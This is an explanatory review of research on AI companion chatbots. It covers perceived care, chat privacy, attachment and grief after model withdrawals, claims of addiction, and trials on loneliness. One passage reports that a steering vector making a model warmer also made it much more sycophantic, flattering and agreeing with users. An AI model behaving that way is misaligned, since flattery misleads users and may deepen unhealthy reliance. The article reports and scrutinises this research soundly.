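Whether the belief is right depends on what caring involves. *Tool or Companion?* distinguishes sharing another person's emotion, understanding it, and wanting to help because of it. Chatbots do well at something like understanding, and Yin and colleagues found the AI better than people at detecting emotions. But Wenger and colleagues think AI has no emotional experience to share and no genuine motive to relieve suffering. Most people seem to start from a similar view, since Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) cite research in which people saw AI as unable to truly feel or care.

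Defenders of AI empathy reply that what counts is how the recipient feels. A person who is comforted at three in the morning has received something valuable, and software doesn't get tired of listening. This is a good argument that the comfort is real, but it doesn't establish goodwill. People rely on a friend's goodwill mainly when the friend's interests differ from their own, for example when the honest answer is unwelcome or when it would be better to end the conversation. In an AI product, the developer decides what happens in those cases and may earn more if the user stays. Some developers do train their models to put the user's well-being first, which does protect the user. But the user is still trusting the company's decisions, which can change with the next update.

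The usual signs of care are also unreliable here. Participants in all four of Wenger and colleagues' studies thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies than into the human ones, and they felt more cared for when they perceived more effort. A long, thoughtful message from a person is evidence of concern because it takes time and attention to write, but a model can produce one for very little money. Self-disclosure is unreliable too, since the treasured memories that made Kleinert and colleagues' students feel close to the AI's characters were made up.

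Some users value the conversations even though they know AI doesn't care about them. One of Elon's respondents wrote that it doesn't, "though it is good at making me feel like it does".

### Trusting the privacy of the chat

Companion users are more sceptical about privacy. Only 31% have complete trust or a lot of trust that their conversations with AI are private and confidential, and 22% have none at all. Since 39% tell AI things they wouldn't tell other people, at least 8% of companion users must do so without much trust that the chat is private. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the users who trust that their chats are private will have no such secrets to tell.

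Their caution is justified. Most products store conversations, and any memories of them, on the company's servers. Deleting a chat doesn't always remove it at once. OpenAI's stated practice has been to erase deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. Companies also use conversations to train new models. In August 2025, Anthropic told users of its consumer plans that it would train on their chats unless they opted out, and would keep the chats it used for up to five years.

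Companies mostly use software to read chats, as Anthropic did in its search for emotional conversations, but people sometimes read them too. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when a user appears to be planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to human reviewers, who can refer the case to the police. It said it was not then referring self-harm cases to the police. One of Elon's respondents described AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". Whether anyone acts depends on the company's rules, which users may not know.

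Conversations can also influence which ads people see. This happens in ChatGPT, although OpenAI says it doesn't show the chats to advertisers. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its assistant to personalise ads in most countries, but promised to leave out topics such as health and religion. About a third of Elon's companion users had used Meta AI.

Courts can override a company's privacy promises. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. The order came in a copyright case between OpenAI and publishers including the New York Times, in which the users had no part. The duty to preserve new chats ended that September, but in November the court told OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Even without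 a name, someone who has described their marriage, job and home town in detail may still be recognisable.

Conversations with a therapist or lawyer are usually legally protected from disclosure in court. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT have no equivalent protection and that the company could have to produce them in a lawsuit. Another of Elon's respondents called AI "my only real buddy that won't betray me", but the company operating a chatbot may have to hand over what users tell it.

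In Shi and colleagues' studies, people who chose the AI rated it as more confidential than a human stranger, by about one point out of seven. They were partly right, depending on whom they wanted to keep the secret from. An AI is unlikely to tell a user's mother about their depression or their boss about their drinking, though anyone who opens the account could read about both. Many people worry most about people they know finding out, and for them the AI may well be safer than a talkative friend. But unlike a friend, the AI keeps a searchable, word-for-word record that a company can analyse and a court can demand.

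## Do people become attached to an AI?

Some people become attached to an AI, in the everyday sense that they feel close to it and are sad to lose it. A month of short daily chats produced mild attachment of this kind in ordinary British adults, and some long-term users of companion apps have grieved after a software update. Psychologists disagree about whether these bonds are attachment in the stricter sense used in their field, and the case for calling them an addiction is weaker.

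### An experiment with adjustable warmth

The best evidence on how such bonds begin comes from Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Their survey of British adults was also the entry questionnaire for a large experiment, which they published in December 2025. They made five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to acting eager for a relationship with the user, and randomly assigned each participant to talk to one version for a month.

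The model was Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta lets anyone download and modify. As the model processes a text, each of its layers represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can shift a model's behaviour by adding another list of numbers, a steering vector, to the activations at one layer. If h stands for the activations and v for the steering vector, the rest of the model receives

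h + λv

instead of h. The number λ (lambda) sets the dose. At λ = 1 the model gets the full vector, at 0.5 half of it and at 0 none. At −1 the researchers subtract the vector, which pushes the model the opposite way. The trial used these four doses and −0.5.

To find v, the researchers generated about 16,000 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. Relationship-seeking replies might include jokes, expressions of emotion, claims to have lived through something, or increasingly personal disclosures. The researchers adjusted v until adding it made these replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely.

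A written instruction to be warm or cold would have been simpler, but participants could have persuaded the model to change its tone. In simulated conversations where users asked for a different tone halfway through, for example with "talk to me like we're close friends", models that had only written instructions drifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered ones drifted by less than a quarter of a point. The unsteered model also drifted, so the researchers left it out of the main results and compared the two warm versions (λ above 0) with the two cold ones (λ below 0).

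The vector changed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, as well as warmth. Scores on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. Some of the effects may therefore come from the AI agreeing with people more, and the experiment can't separate these from the effects of warmth.

Of the 2,028 adults who filled in the questionnaire, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the last session. Each weekday chat took five to ten minutes, and participants earned £12 an hour. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the AI could draw on earlier chats. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but the researchers didn't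 randomly assign people to the two trials, so comparisons between the trials are weaker.

### Liking versus wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues looked for a similar split in how people respond to AI. They measured liking by having participants rate the AI after every chat. As a proxy for wanting, they measured separation distress by having participants rate statements every Friday such as "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

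The table shows how much higher the warm versions scored than the cold ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Feels connected to and understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Relies on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
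| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 |
| AI assistants are conscious | +4.9 |

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of that change came from people tiring of the warm versions and half from people coming to like the cold ones. Ratings of helpfulness stayed level, so participants seem to have lost interest in the warmth without finding the AI less useful.

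Separation distress rose over the same month, by 1.9 points a week across all versions. It rose slightly faster with the warmer versions, by an extra 0.61 points a week for each unit of λ, according to Kirk and colleagues. The average warm version (λ = 0.75) and the average cold one (λ = −0.75) are 1.5 units apart, so the gap in distress between them widened by about 0.9 points a week. This result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The steady six-point gap in the table is much firmer evidence that warmth makes people sadder to part with an AI.

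Participants also felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went by, and the decline was faster with the warm versions. They missed the AI more while feeling less connected to it. In a good human relationship, the initial excitement also wears off, but people usually come to feel better understood.

Besides collecting ratings, the researchers tested how people would act. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Still, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more separation distress than those who left at once (65.6 points versus 35.9). Some were presumably just being polite. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% would say goodbye to an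 AI they had met once.

Overall, how often people said goodbye didn't differ significantly between warm and cold versions of the AI, because people also said goodbye fairly often to the coldest version. But they enjoyed the coldest version less, and about 16% of its users felt more negative towards the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth (λ = 0.5) and were lower at the maximum. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. An AI that gushes or claims to have had a childhood may put people off in the same way. The researchers place the typical 2025 commercial model at about λ = 0.3, fairly near the peak.

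People who discussed personal matters with the AI relied on it more than those who debated policy, by 8.6 points, three times the effect of warmth. The gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Part of it comes from the questions used, because one asked whether people had acted on the AI's advice that week, and a debate about UK policy produces little advice to act on. But the gap in how comfortable people felt sharing personal thoughts more than doubled over the month, which is harder to attribute to the choice of questions.

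People could easily tell whether the AI remembered them, but memory didn't affect how much they liked it and had little or no effect on most other measures. People also thought that warm versions without memory remembered earlier chats better than cold versions did.

None of this made people feel better for long. During each chat, the warm versions lifted mood slightly more than the cold ones, by 2.5 points, but this effect shrank over the month. At the end, the two groups had practically the same emotional health, loneliness and social connection. People who had discussed personal matters ended with very slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy (by 0.06 standard deviations). But they were no worse off than people who had only one session, and the difference arose because the policy group had improved.

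### From tool towards friend

Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week to place the AI on a line from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend". The average rating stayed on the tool side in every group, but the warm versions moved ratings 14.5 points towards "friend", one of the biggest effects in the study. The shift appeared by the first Friday and hardly changed afterwards, so people may form a first impression of an AI's character within about five short conversations.

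People's beliefs about AI in general also changed. At the end of the month, those who had talked to a warm version rated AI assistants 11 points higher on how conscious they seemed. They were also 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI assistants really are conscious, feel emotions or mind being insulted, though most participants still thought AI was not conscious. A single session with a warm version had no such effect a month later.

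The warm versions expressed emotions and claimed experiences, so some of these participants may have believed what the AI said about itself. An average shift of five points could mean that nearly everyone became slightly less sure, or that a few people changed their minds completely. Still, a few hours with one chatbot changed people's answers to questions about AI assistants in general.

### What "one in 23" means

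Kirk and colleagues found that for every 23 people who talk to a relationship-seeking AI, one more shows signs of becoming dependent on it. They based this on two trends for each participant, one for liking the AI and one for separation distress. Both trends rose in 45.2% of people and both fell in 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the AI more but felt less sad at parting. The remaining 23.0% came to like it less but felt sadder at parting, which the researchers treat as a signal that dependency is forming.

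This pattern was more common with the warm versions. The researchers express the difference as a "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology:

1 ÷ (risk with warm AI − risk with cold AI) = 23

The risk difference of 1/23, or about 4.3 percentage points, and the reported odds ratio of 1.28 together imply that about 25 in 100 people would show the pattern with a warm AI and 21 in 100 with a cold one. The effect is larger when warmth and personal topics go together, as they usually do with an AI companion. About 27% of people who discussed personal topics with a warm AI showed the pattern, compared with about 18% of those who debated policy with a cold one, a difference of one person in 11.

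The "one in 23" figure compares a warm AI with a colder one, so it isn't the share of AI users who become dependent. About a fifth of the people with the cold AI also showed the pattern. No group went without AI for the month, and such a group couldn't have answered the question about sadness because they would have had no conversations to miss. A trial can compare using AI with giving it up. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT users stop using AI assistants for two weeks, but they measured loneliness and social contact, not attachment.

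The pattern is also a weak test of dependency, because the main analysis considers only the direction of each trend. Someone whose sadness rose from 20 to 22 while their enjoyment fell from 80 to 79 would count. Enjoyment of the warm AI started high and tended to fall, while enjoyment of the cold AI tended to rise, so more people in the warm group would fit the pattern even if wanting had grown equally in both groups. Many of the extra cases may only reflect the novelty wearing off, and people still found the warm versions more engaging at the end.

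Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the AI. This could well reflect attachment, because people often notice how much they value something when it is about to go. But participants were also finishing a month of paid daily sessions, and 93% of them said they had enjoyed the study. Some would probably have been sad to finish even if the sessions had not involved an AI. Sadness also rose in the cold groups, which fits that explanation.

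The ending was the same for everybody, so it can't by itself explain the six-point gap between warm and cold. But it makes the upward trend hard to interpret, especially with only four Fridays of data. The researchers could have tested this by ending access early for some participants, or by giving another group a daily chat with a stranger. The experiment provides good evidence that a warm AI makes people sadder to lose it, but weak evidence that their desire for it keeps growing on its own.

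### When companies change or withdraw a companion

Studies that assign people a chatbot for a month can't show what happens to someone who has spent years with a companion they chose. Companies have accidentally provided some evidence by changing their products. In February 2023, Replika stopped its characters from taking part in erotic role-play, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. The change also affected paying adults in other countries, some of whom experienced it as a romantic rejection. In late March, the company restored the earlier version for people who had joined before February.

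Many people had built companions on GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users complained that the new model was colder, and within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to the old one again. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but at ChatGPT's size that is hundreds of thousands of people.

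Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues that used the Replika change and the GPT-5 launch as natural experiments. They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common, and users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among the posts about losing an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

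These percentages describe posts and would exaggerate how common such reactions are among users. Few people join a forum about their chatbot, and those who are upset have more reason to post. Some negative posts about GPT-5 will also have come from people who never thought of ChatGPT as a companion and disliked the new model for other reasons. But OpenAI restored GPT-4o to subscribers during the 30 days studied, so the figures may understate how people would have reacted if it had remained unavailable. Replika restored its old version only after that period.

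To test whether people were grieving or merely annoyed, the researchers also asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost various things, including their companion, a favourite app, a game character, a car and a pet (De Freitas, 2026, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*). Users didn't expect to be noticeably more disappointed about losing the companion than about losing the rest, but they expected to mourn it more than anything else except a pet. The comparison is clever because an angry customer would be disappointed but wouldn't mourn. However, it relies on people's predictions, and people tend to overestimate how badly a loss will affect them.

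Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship when the researchers asked them similar questions. If they were given the same list of relationships, that includes strangers and acquaintances. Far more people turn to general-purpose assistants than to companion apps for company, so the Replika results probably describe a small and unusually devoted group.

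Losing a companion altogether can be worse than seeing it change. When the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research cited in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026). *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that no platform had deliberately designed a way for these relationships to end. Giving notice, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is a start. Judging by the trial participants who chose to say goodbye, many users would probably take up the offer of a proper ending, but reactions to the coldest version show that a bad one can leave people feeling worse.

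### Is it attachment in the psychologist's sense?

Attachment theory began as an account of the bond between infants and their caregivers. Such a bond has four markers. The attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them for comfort when upset, becomes distressed at separation, and draws enough security from the bond to explore the world. Psychologists call the source of comfort a "safe haven" and the source of security a "secure base".

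De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four features of attachment. Among 14 Replika users interviewed, some talked to it daily and some kept it open while they worked, which looks like a wish to stay close. People turn to companions for comfort when they are lonely or upset, and their reactions to updates look like separation distress. De Freitas also calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine attractions that other targets of attachment offer only in part. For example, a dog is always pleased to see its owner but can't discuss a bad day at work, and a friend who can discuss it may not be available.

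*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes a more sceptical review, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026. Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and their colleagues examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots against the four markers. They concluded that people form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies don't establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

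One of the 12 studies shows why the reviewers were unconvinced. It surveyed students who used Replika, and 90% of them felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. This is evidence that Replika comforted them, but it doesn't show whether losing it would have distressed them or whether it gave them the confidence to do things they would otherwise have avoided. A person can also enjoy a chatbot's company, or think of it as humanlike, without being attached to it, and the reviewers argue that researchers often confuse these with attachment.

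The review has its own weaknesses. It is a narrative review, so it interprets the studies without pooling their results. The records of the original database search were lost, so every source had to be checked again; two were dropped, and one that had been missed was added. The review describes the final set as non-exhaustive. The set covers technologies as different as remote-controlled field robots and modern chatbots, and it stops at 2025, before the journal version of De Freitas's study of grief came out in 2026.

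The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest, because both find the secure base the weakest part of the case for attachment. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for it is the most tentative. The best evidence is a six-week study in which students with a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students without one. That is encouraging, but an app that gives useful advice could have the same effect without any bond. The evidence for separation distress is much better, at least among committed users of companion apps. It is reasonable to say that some people meet three of the four markers, though no study here tracked all four in the same people.

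The missing marker of attachment is added confidence. A toddler who knows that a parent is nearby will wander further and try more things, and a good marriage can give an adult similar confidence. If an AI companion comforts its users and they are distressed when it goes, but it doesn't make them more confident in between, they get the main drawback of attachment and only some of the benefit.

Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure attachment to an AI. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial from October 2026, describes an AI Attachment Scale that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 participants. Its three parts are emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. Only emotional closeness has much to do with the four markers. Someone could score highly on moral regard, for example, because they believe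 in being polite to machines.

### Is it addiction?

Behavioural addiction normally involves losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or carrying on despite harm. Being sad to lose something, as most pet owners would be to lose a pet, is not enough. AI addiction is not an official diagnosis, and researchers who think it should be rely mainly on what users write about themselves.

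A team at the University of British Columbia examined 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to a chatbot or feared they might be. The team compared the posts with six standard components of behavioural addiction, including conflict with other parts of life and relapse after trying to stop. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) quotes the first author, Karen Shen, as saying their paper is the first "to make a strong case for AI addiction". The posts fell into three patterns: role-play and fantasy worlds, emotional attachment, and endless questions and answers.

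The study is good evidence that some people struggle to stop using AI and are unhappy about it. It can't show how common that is, because the researchers selected posts in which people already described themselves as addicted. Those descriptions may not mean addiction in the clinical sense, since people also use the word loosely about things like podcasts. Two of the three patterns don't require any bond with the AI, so attachment can't be the whole explanation even if the researchers are right about addiction.

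In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the same six components on a much larger scale, using 8,207 interactions with AI companions extracted from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities. AI romantic partners were often linked to mood changes (38%) and strong attachment (15%), but disruption to people's lives was more common with AI coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). The AI relationships that look most intense may therefore not be the most harmful, though these findings are all inferred from what people chose to post.

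The way Agarwal and colleagues counted signs of addiction confuses it with attachment. One of the six standard components of addiction is tolerance, the need for more of something to get the same effect. They relabelled it "attachment to chatbot", so a user who wrote about a strong bond could be counted as showing a sign of addiction. Much of this research has the same problem. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of work on problematic AI use, cites a definition of generative AI addiction that includes "excessive attachment". Studies that use this definition can't be used to test whether attachment leads to addiction.

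Questionnaires have a similar problem. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that many "AI dependence" scales adapt questions about social media or smartphones, and that some may confuse emotional with practical dependence. A programmer who depends on an AI assistant for work and a widower who talks to one every night could get the same score.

*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* suggests a stricter rule, that we speak of dependence only when someone has lost control or come to harm. By that rule, the 23% of Kirk and colleagues' participants who liked the AI less and missed it more weren't dependent, because they talked to the AI when the study told them to and nobody showed that they had lost control. Kirk and colleagues note that their results differ from severe addiction. A larger dose of a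 drug typically deepens dependence, whereas their most relationship-seeking AI put people off. The warm versions also had no measurable effect on wellbeing.

The best attempt so far to separate these things is Nguyen and colleagues' study of chats donated by Character.AI and Replika users. They excluded 41 transcripts that were purely role-play, because what a character says in a story may not reflect the user's feelings. They analysed the other 114, which came from 110 adults. Annotators looked separately for visible harm and for behaviours linked to emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or handing important judgements to the AI.

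The researchers found at least one overreliance behaviour in 63.2% of the conversations and harm in 10.5%. A single message was enough for a conversation to count towards the first figure, and a transcript could cover months of chat. Only 9.8% of users' messages contained such a behaviour. Overreliance did not always come with harm. The harm figure is a rough guide at best, because it represents 12 transcripts from people willing to share their private chats with researchers. It would also miss offline harm that the user never mentioned, such as a lost friendship.

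Some people are probably at more risk than others. Dolan cites a study in which people who worry about rejection in their relationships reported more problematic chatbot use, particularly if they saw the AI as humanlike. The study was correlational, so it is unclear whether their worries led to the problematic use.

The October editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes a more useful test than asking whether a user is "addicted". It suggests that the danger may lie in inflexibility, when someone can't adapt to any change in one particular AI relationship and the distress persists or interferes with daily life. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis, not an established syndrome. Researchers could test it the next time a company retires a popular model, by measuring users' attachment beforehand and seeing who is still struggling months later. The studies of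 Replika and GPT-5 followed forum posts for only 30 days, so they don't show how many grieving users had recovered by the summer or found a new companion.

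## Do AI companions reduce loneliness?

A conversation with an AI companion usually makes people feel less lonely for a while, but there is little evidence that regular conversations make them less lonely in general. Psychologists define loneliness as the unpleasant feeling of having less social connection than one wants, so it doesn't depend only on how many friends a person has. They measure it with questionnaires, most often a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which includes items such as "I feel left out". Some researchers ask people how lonely they feel right now and others ask how lonely they usually feel, which explains much of the disagreement between studies.

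### Relief after one conversation

The best-known evidence of a benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). One experiment randomly assigned online participants to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. The AI was a talkative character called Jessie, which ran on a variant of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The researchers tried to convince another group that Jessie was a person, but only 37% believed it, and they excluded the rest. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale just before and just after the 15 minutes.

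| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The AI and the human partner reduced loneliness by almost the same amount, which is the basis for the claim that a companion works as well as a person. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment was too small to establish this, because it could have missed a noticeable difference between the two. The human partner was also a stranger doing a paid task. The YouTube group had 37 people, too few to rule out a small benefit. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 recruits for failing a question about the procedure, but the results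 were similar with them included.

In a larger experiment in the same paper, 1,381 people were each given one of three chatbots based on GPT-4: a caring companion, a formal assistant that helped without expressing emotion, or a limited chatbot that could only do grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and didn't change significantly with the limited chatbot. Since all three used the same model, the difference must have come from their instructions.

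De Freitas and colleagues think the companion reduced loneliness mainly by making people feel heard. Participants rated it 70.6 out of 100 on this, compared with 24.9 for the assistant. This explanation seems likely, but the researchers didn't vary feeling heard on its own, and people who had just cheered up may have rated the chatbot more generously. In a further experiment, they asked about loneliness only after the chat, in case asking twice had revealed the study's purpose. People who had talked to the companion still scored 11.3 points lower than people given the limited chatbot.

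The researchers also tested whether the effect lasts. For a week, participants talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day. Jessie now ran on GPT-4 and had a memory of earlier chats. A control group only answered the loneliness questions once a day. Among the 314 people who completed the week with Jessie, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day and then stayed about the same size.

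But loneliness also fell in the control group, by about 1.4 points a day, perhaps because participants found it caring to be asked every day how they felt. The general decline over the week therefore can't be attributed to the chatbot. The relief from each session also seems to have worn off by the next day, since chatbot users apparently started their sessions no less lonely than the control group. They averaged 36.6 before sessions, while the control group scored 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on days 2, 3 and 5.

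The 2024 draft of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (Journal of Consumer Research, 2026) concluded that an AI companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". The published version describes "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", which is a more accurate summary of the same experiment.

### Trials lasting two to four weeks

Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, compared a chatbot with a person over two weeks. The 296 participants were in their first semester at university, when many people are lonely. Every day, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year, another texted a chatbot called Sam, and a third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Li and her colleagues had designed Sam to behave like an ideal supportive friend. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only the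 students who texted another person were less lonely on day 15. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting than after journaling.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of expressed empathy can't explain the result. Students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person, and Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it, though the trial didn't test this separately. Some companions do give users something to look after. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Replika users who felt obliged to meet their chatbot's emotional needs. It would be useful to know whether a chatbot that asks for help reduces loneliness more than one that only offers it.

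Another, simpler explanation, which De Freitas suggests, is that people may value a fellow first-year as a potential friend who may introduce them to others. He also points out that the paired students had met briefly face to face, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier sessions. The meeting could matter a lot, but memory probably matters less, since it made little difference in the month-long British trial of warm and cold chatbots. Li's trial could also have missed a small benefit from Sam, because it had only about 100 students in each group.

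In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika, a commercial chatbot, or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. They checked time-stamped screenshots to make sure participants did so. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

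The groups did differ in what the researchers call the desire to connect socially. On a five-point scale, the Replika group scored 1.95 on day 7 and the word-game group 1.46. The gap was similar on day 14 but not significant on day 21. Guingrich and Graziano take this to mean that Replika users wanted more contact with other people, which would be encouraging. However, the three questions asked whether people wanted or needed company, support or someone to talk to "right now", and someone who feels lonely would also say yes.

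Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to think it had helped their social lives, with a correlation of 0.71 on day 21. But they didn't score any higher on a separate 18-item questionnaire about their social health. The questionnaire may have missed a real benefit, or participants may have credited Replika with one that didn't exist. Some people also attributed a mind to the word games, and they tended to report that the games had affected their relationships more. Part of the pattern may therefore come from people who give high ratings to everything.

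Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Voice seemed at first to ease loneliness more than text, but the advantage shrank at high levels of use. Personal topics led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones.

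Average loneliness across all these versions fell very slightly during the month. Guingrich and Graziano note that nobody in the trial went without ChatGPT, so loneliness might have fallen anyway. Kirk and colleagues found no effect of a warmer AI on loneliness after a month.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT in the MIT and OpenAI trial were lonelier at the end. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so lonelier people may simply have talked for longer. The link was also very weak.

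### A year of surveys

No trial has assigned people a companion for a year, so the longest-running evidence comes from surveys. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

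Folk and Dunn found that when people felt more emotionally isolated, they tended to use chatbots more four months later. When people used chatbots more, they also tended to feel more isolated four months later. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling less connected.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by arguing that social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months of chatbot use wouldn't change it much, whereas feelings of isolation come and go more easily.

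Alternatively, the single question about isolation may have been too crude. Someone who feels more isolated than their answer suggests will probably use a chatbot more and report more isolation in the next survey, even if the chatbot has no effect on them. Chatbot use would then predict later isolation only because it reflects isolation that the first answer missed. A broader and more reliable measure would miss less, so the link would shrink or vanish, as it did here. Both explanations fit the results, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

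They did account for major life events, such as moving house, a breakup or becoming a parent. But slower changes, such as worsening depression, could also increase both chatbot use and isolation.

### Do lonely people seek out AI, or does AI make people lonely?

There is good evidence that loneliness leads people to AI companions. Both of Folk and Dunn's measures support this, as do app reviews. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of Replika's reviews in Apple's App Store mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. The Replika reviews that mentioned it had higher ratings than the rest (4.73 stars against 3.96), so many lonely users evidently like the app, though people who tried it and gave up may be less likely to write a review.

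The evidence that AI makes people lonelier is weaker, and much of it comes from surveys that questioned people only once. In the most prominent, published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI and analysed chats that 237 of them donated. People who named companionship as their main reason for using the app reported lower well-being than other users, by about half a standard deviation (0.48). The gap was wider among those who used the app more intensely or disclosed more about themselves. Across the whole sample, however, more intense use was associated with higher well-being.

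This survey provides less evidence about loneliness than its press coverage suggests. Loneliness was only one of six items in its measure of well-being, which also covered life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, social support and belonging. Only 11.8% of participants named companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, so the central comparison involves about 130 people. Of the participants who gave a different main reason, 46.8% still described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner". Some of those who picked companionship may therefore differ from the others mainly in how unhappy they are with the rest of their social lives.

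Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* says that users with few offline ties "felt more lonely after" seeking emotional support from chatbots, but a one-time survey can't show whether their loneliness changed. Unhappy people may confide more in chatbots because they have more to talk about, which would also explain why users who disclosed more had lower well-being.

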